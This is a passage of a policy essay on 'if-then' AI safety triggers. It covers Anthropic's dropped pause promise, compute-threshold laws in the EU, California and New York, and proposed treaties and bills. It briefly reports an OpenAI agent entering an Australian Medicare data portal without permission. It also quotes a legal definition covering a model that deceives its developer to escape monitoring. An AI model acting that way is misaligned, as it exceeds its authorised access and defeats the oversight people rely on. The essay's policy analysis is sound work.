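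Anthropic's old promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pause was binding.

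### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about version 3.0, because without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after reading it more closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think being honest about that is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead.

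Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and used the escape clause when needed. Williams and Freund object that this would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the risk. But version 3.0 leaves much of that temptation in place. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, as long as its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, approve the Risk Report. Using the escape clause would at least have forced Anthropic to announce, on a particular day, that it was going ahead without safeguards it had called necessary. Williams and Freund agree that disclosing high risk in a Risk Report would not cause the same reaction as breaking a promise.

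Some critics say they no longer trust Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct it. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside the company had a vote to block the change. Level 3 survived, and it was specific, affordable and already in place. The part of the promise that failed was vague and expensive, and it required Anthropic to certify the condition that would trigger a consequence for Anthropic itself.

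### What companies promise now

Two narrower promises to delay remain in version 3.0. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

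Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition holds. This uncertainty tends to keep the delay from starting, which is the wrong default for a safety trigger.

Versions 3.1 to 3.3 did not restore the old promise, although Anthropic states in 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, as current.

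Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals. One was to build a system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. A goal without a penalty can evidently work when the company wants to reach it and thinks it can.

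On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was voluntary and came nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise that might have required it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that delaying a release may cost a company less than it fears. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in development, as opposed to release, "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

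Other companies have given themselves similar flexibility. Google's 2024 framework allowed it to add other protections, such as earlier warning tests, instead of pausing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI now also wants to pace development.

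In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What current law triggers

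Three laws already attach duties to AI models whose training compute, the number of calculations used to train them, exceeds a threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

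| Law | Condition | What starts automatically | What depends on a later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Whether to accept a developer's argument that the model is an exception, impose a fine, or restrict or recall the model |
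| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in yearly revenue for the strictest duties | The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Whether the attorney general sues for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Whether the attorney general sues for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

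None of these laws makes a pause automatic. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

The EU comes closest to an automatic trigger. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its serious risks acceptable. A regulator oversees this if-then commitment, but the developer still decides first whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties for the largest models since August 2026, and it can order a company to withdraw one but is not required to.

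California's law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a voluntary promise to pause becomes a legal duty if the framework includes it. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet such requirements and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

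Training compute is easy to count, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it a necessary but imperfect tool for deciding which models need closer inspection. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, as the stock market's old 250-point threshold did. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. In a little over two years, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 and fall below the thresholds in all three laws. Regulators therefore need the power to lower the threshold. The European Commission can do this, but in California the legislature has to act.

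### Three proposals with power to stop a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation in June. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

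| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Anthropic's framework | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Training compute above a threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | One of four listed violations | Superintelligence or one of several "precursor" traits |
| Certifier | A network of government AI safety institutes | A federal agency, possibly with a court | Most likely the new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
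| Consequence | Governments pause the model's development | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | A ban, along with a pause in advanced AI development |
| Escape route | A government does not enforce the pause, or leaves the treaty | The agency does not act, the court refuses, or the company finds a lenient evaluator | Officials interpret the traits narrowly |

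The treaty would automatically require outside testing of any model that crosses the compute threshold, and audits of its developer's security and management. Earlier proposals for international agreements set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set and revise the threshold.

The treaty is unclear about who has to prove what. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the model does pose one. Anthropic's biology results established neither, and results for future models probably won't either. The treaty should state that development stops until the institutes are convinced.

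The treaty is also weak on enforcement because each government would have to stop its own companies. Germany's first emergency brake also relied on state governments to enforce it, and it failed. Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China to join, and accept that the public and policymakers may first have to take the risks more seriously. Countries would therefore need a good deal of political will to adopt the treaty before it could serve as a substitute for political will.

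Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have to test for risks in four areas: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could make the others worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own view. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could then act in any of these cases:

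1. The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

One option is a closed list of triggers, which would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another is to require the agency to sue instead of ordering a remedy itself. In an emergency it could impose a temporary measure, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. These limits would protect companies from a vindictive official, but an alarmed regulator might have to wait for a company or its evaluator to report the danger. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones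 at random.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency "may" act but does not have to, so the framework is not a full trigger law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the proposed system to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. He compares the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, but an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, whereas a company could release a model under Anthropic's framework unless the agency acted.

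A drafter could fairly easily make part of an AI safety law automatic. The law could ban a model's release until the company publishes an evaluation, since checking for publication is a clerical task. Deciding whether the model is too dangerous takes judgment and could stay with the agency and the courts.

The Sanders-Casar bill is closer to an ordinary ban than to a trigger because it would pause advanced AI development immediately. Its list of precursor traits works like a set of triggers, but Reason argues that existing systems already have some of them. If so, the condition would be met on the day the bill took effect, and its supporters would lose the political advantage of a distant condition.

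### Testing the conditions on two events of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

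On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public.

The table applies each condition to the reported facts, as if it had been in force and had covered both companies.

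| Condition | Medicare breach | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwire for finding or exploiting software flaws much faster | Probably not met | Arguably met |
| Thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.0 | Not met | Not met |
| EU compute threshold | Almost certainly met before the breach, with no pause | Almost certainly met already, with no pause |
| California's "critical safety incident" | Not met | Not met |
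| Treaty's finding of unacceptable risk | Depends on the institutes | Depends on the institutes |
| Anthropic's four violations | Not met by the breach itself | Not met, unless internal use counts as deployment |
| Sanders-Casar traits | Possibly met beforehand | Possibly met beforehand |

California's definition covers serious harm, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe more likely. It does not cover a break-in with minor effects. Anthropic's framework has a similar definition, so its 15-day reporting rule would not have applied to the breach either, even though Australia waited months to hear about it.

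Version 3.0 of Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for hacking. The old version had none either, but it listed hacking as a capability under assessment, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed the reference in version 3.0. Four months later, Anthropic asked the government in its framework to make companies test for hacking as one of the four main risks.

A trigger for the breach should have a low threshold and a cheap consequence. A law could require a company that learns its AI agent has entered a computer system without permission to tell the government and the system's owner within 72 hours. If companies filed 200 reports a year at $25,000 each, the total cost would be $5 million a year. The law would pay for itself if it had at least a 0.5% chance each year of preventing a $1 billion incident.

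A reporting rule would have added little in the cryptography case, because both companies told the US government before they told the public. There was no rule for what should happen next. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, though the companies said they had restricted access to the findings.

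This condition is much easier to certify than the ability to help make a biological weapon, because experts can check a mathematical attack directly. Britain's cybersecurity agency has already confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A law could therefore let a technical agency certify such a discovery and require the company to restrict the model for, say, 90 days while others repair their systems. The agency would have to certify it in secret, because a public notice would show attackers where to look. A secret certification is harder for courts and the public to check, so a judge with a security clearance should review it.

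Stopping the research altogether is more questionable. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If so, a pause in one place would also delay the people trying to find and fix the weaknesses first.

### The new Congress as a policy window

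When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, Kingdon's three streams will be closer on AI than ever before. The breach and the cryptographic weaknesses have given legislators problems to cite. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

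Specialists and companies also have proposals ready. Amodei's November essay lists five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Casar, one of Anthropic's strongest critics in Congress, also wants to limit recursive self-improvement and calls a ban on it a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

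A speed limit on AI progress needs an indicator, and Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year is a possible starting point. If an index of AI capabilities had risen by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, the threshold would be a rise of 20 points in a year. A regulator who waited for a full year of data would act very late, but one who acted on a 5-point rise in one quarter would have more false alarms. The index could also rise because companies bought more chips, rather than because AI was doing the research. The law could therefore use the index only to trigger an inspection, which would determine how much of the research AI was doing.

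Unless Democrats end the filibuster, they will need four Republican senators to pass a power to block models, because reconciliation would almost certainly exclude it. Trump's accord with the companies is voluntary, but the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord could become the basis of a law, but it could also be a half-measure that makes the problem seem fixed and ends the chance to pass something stronger.

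A trigger might win over some of the missing votes, because a senator who doubts that AI will become dangerous can support a rule they expect never to take effect. The easiest trigger to pass would probably combine immediate incident reports, an automatic ban on releasing a model without a published evaluation, and a power to block a dangerous model through the courts. The companies have already accepted audits in principle, and at least one has proposed the rest in some form.

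Waiting for a disaster is also a worse option for AI safety than for most problems. In the earlier illustration, waiting was worth 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.24, because a late measure kept most of its benefit. If the disaster is a pandemic caused with a model's help, most of the harm may come before Congress can vote. Raising the loss from delay from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the value of waiting to 0.04. With the other numbers unchanged, a trigger already in law would be the better choice even if it had only a 9% chance of surviving.

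Opponents may offer to vote for a federal trigger if it preempts, or replaces, state AI laws. Supporters should be careful about accepting, because California's and New York's duties would end at once, while the federal safeguard would depend on a condition and an official willing to certify it. German state leaders made much the same trade in March 2021. Anthropic's framework recommends that Congress not preempt state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes. A bill could also keep the state laws in force until the federal agency has hired its staff, received its budget and completed its first evaluations.
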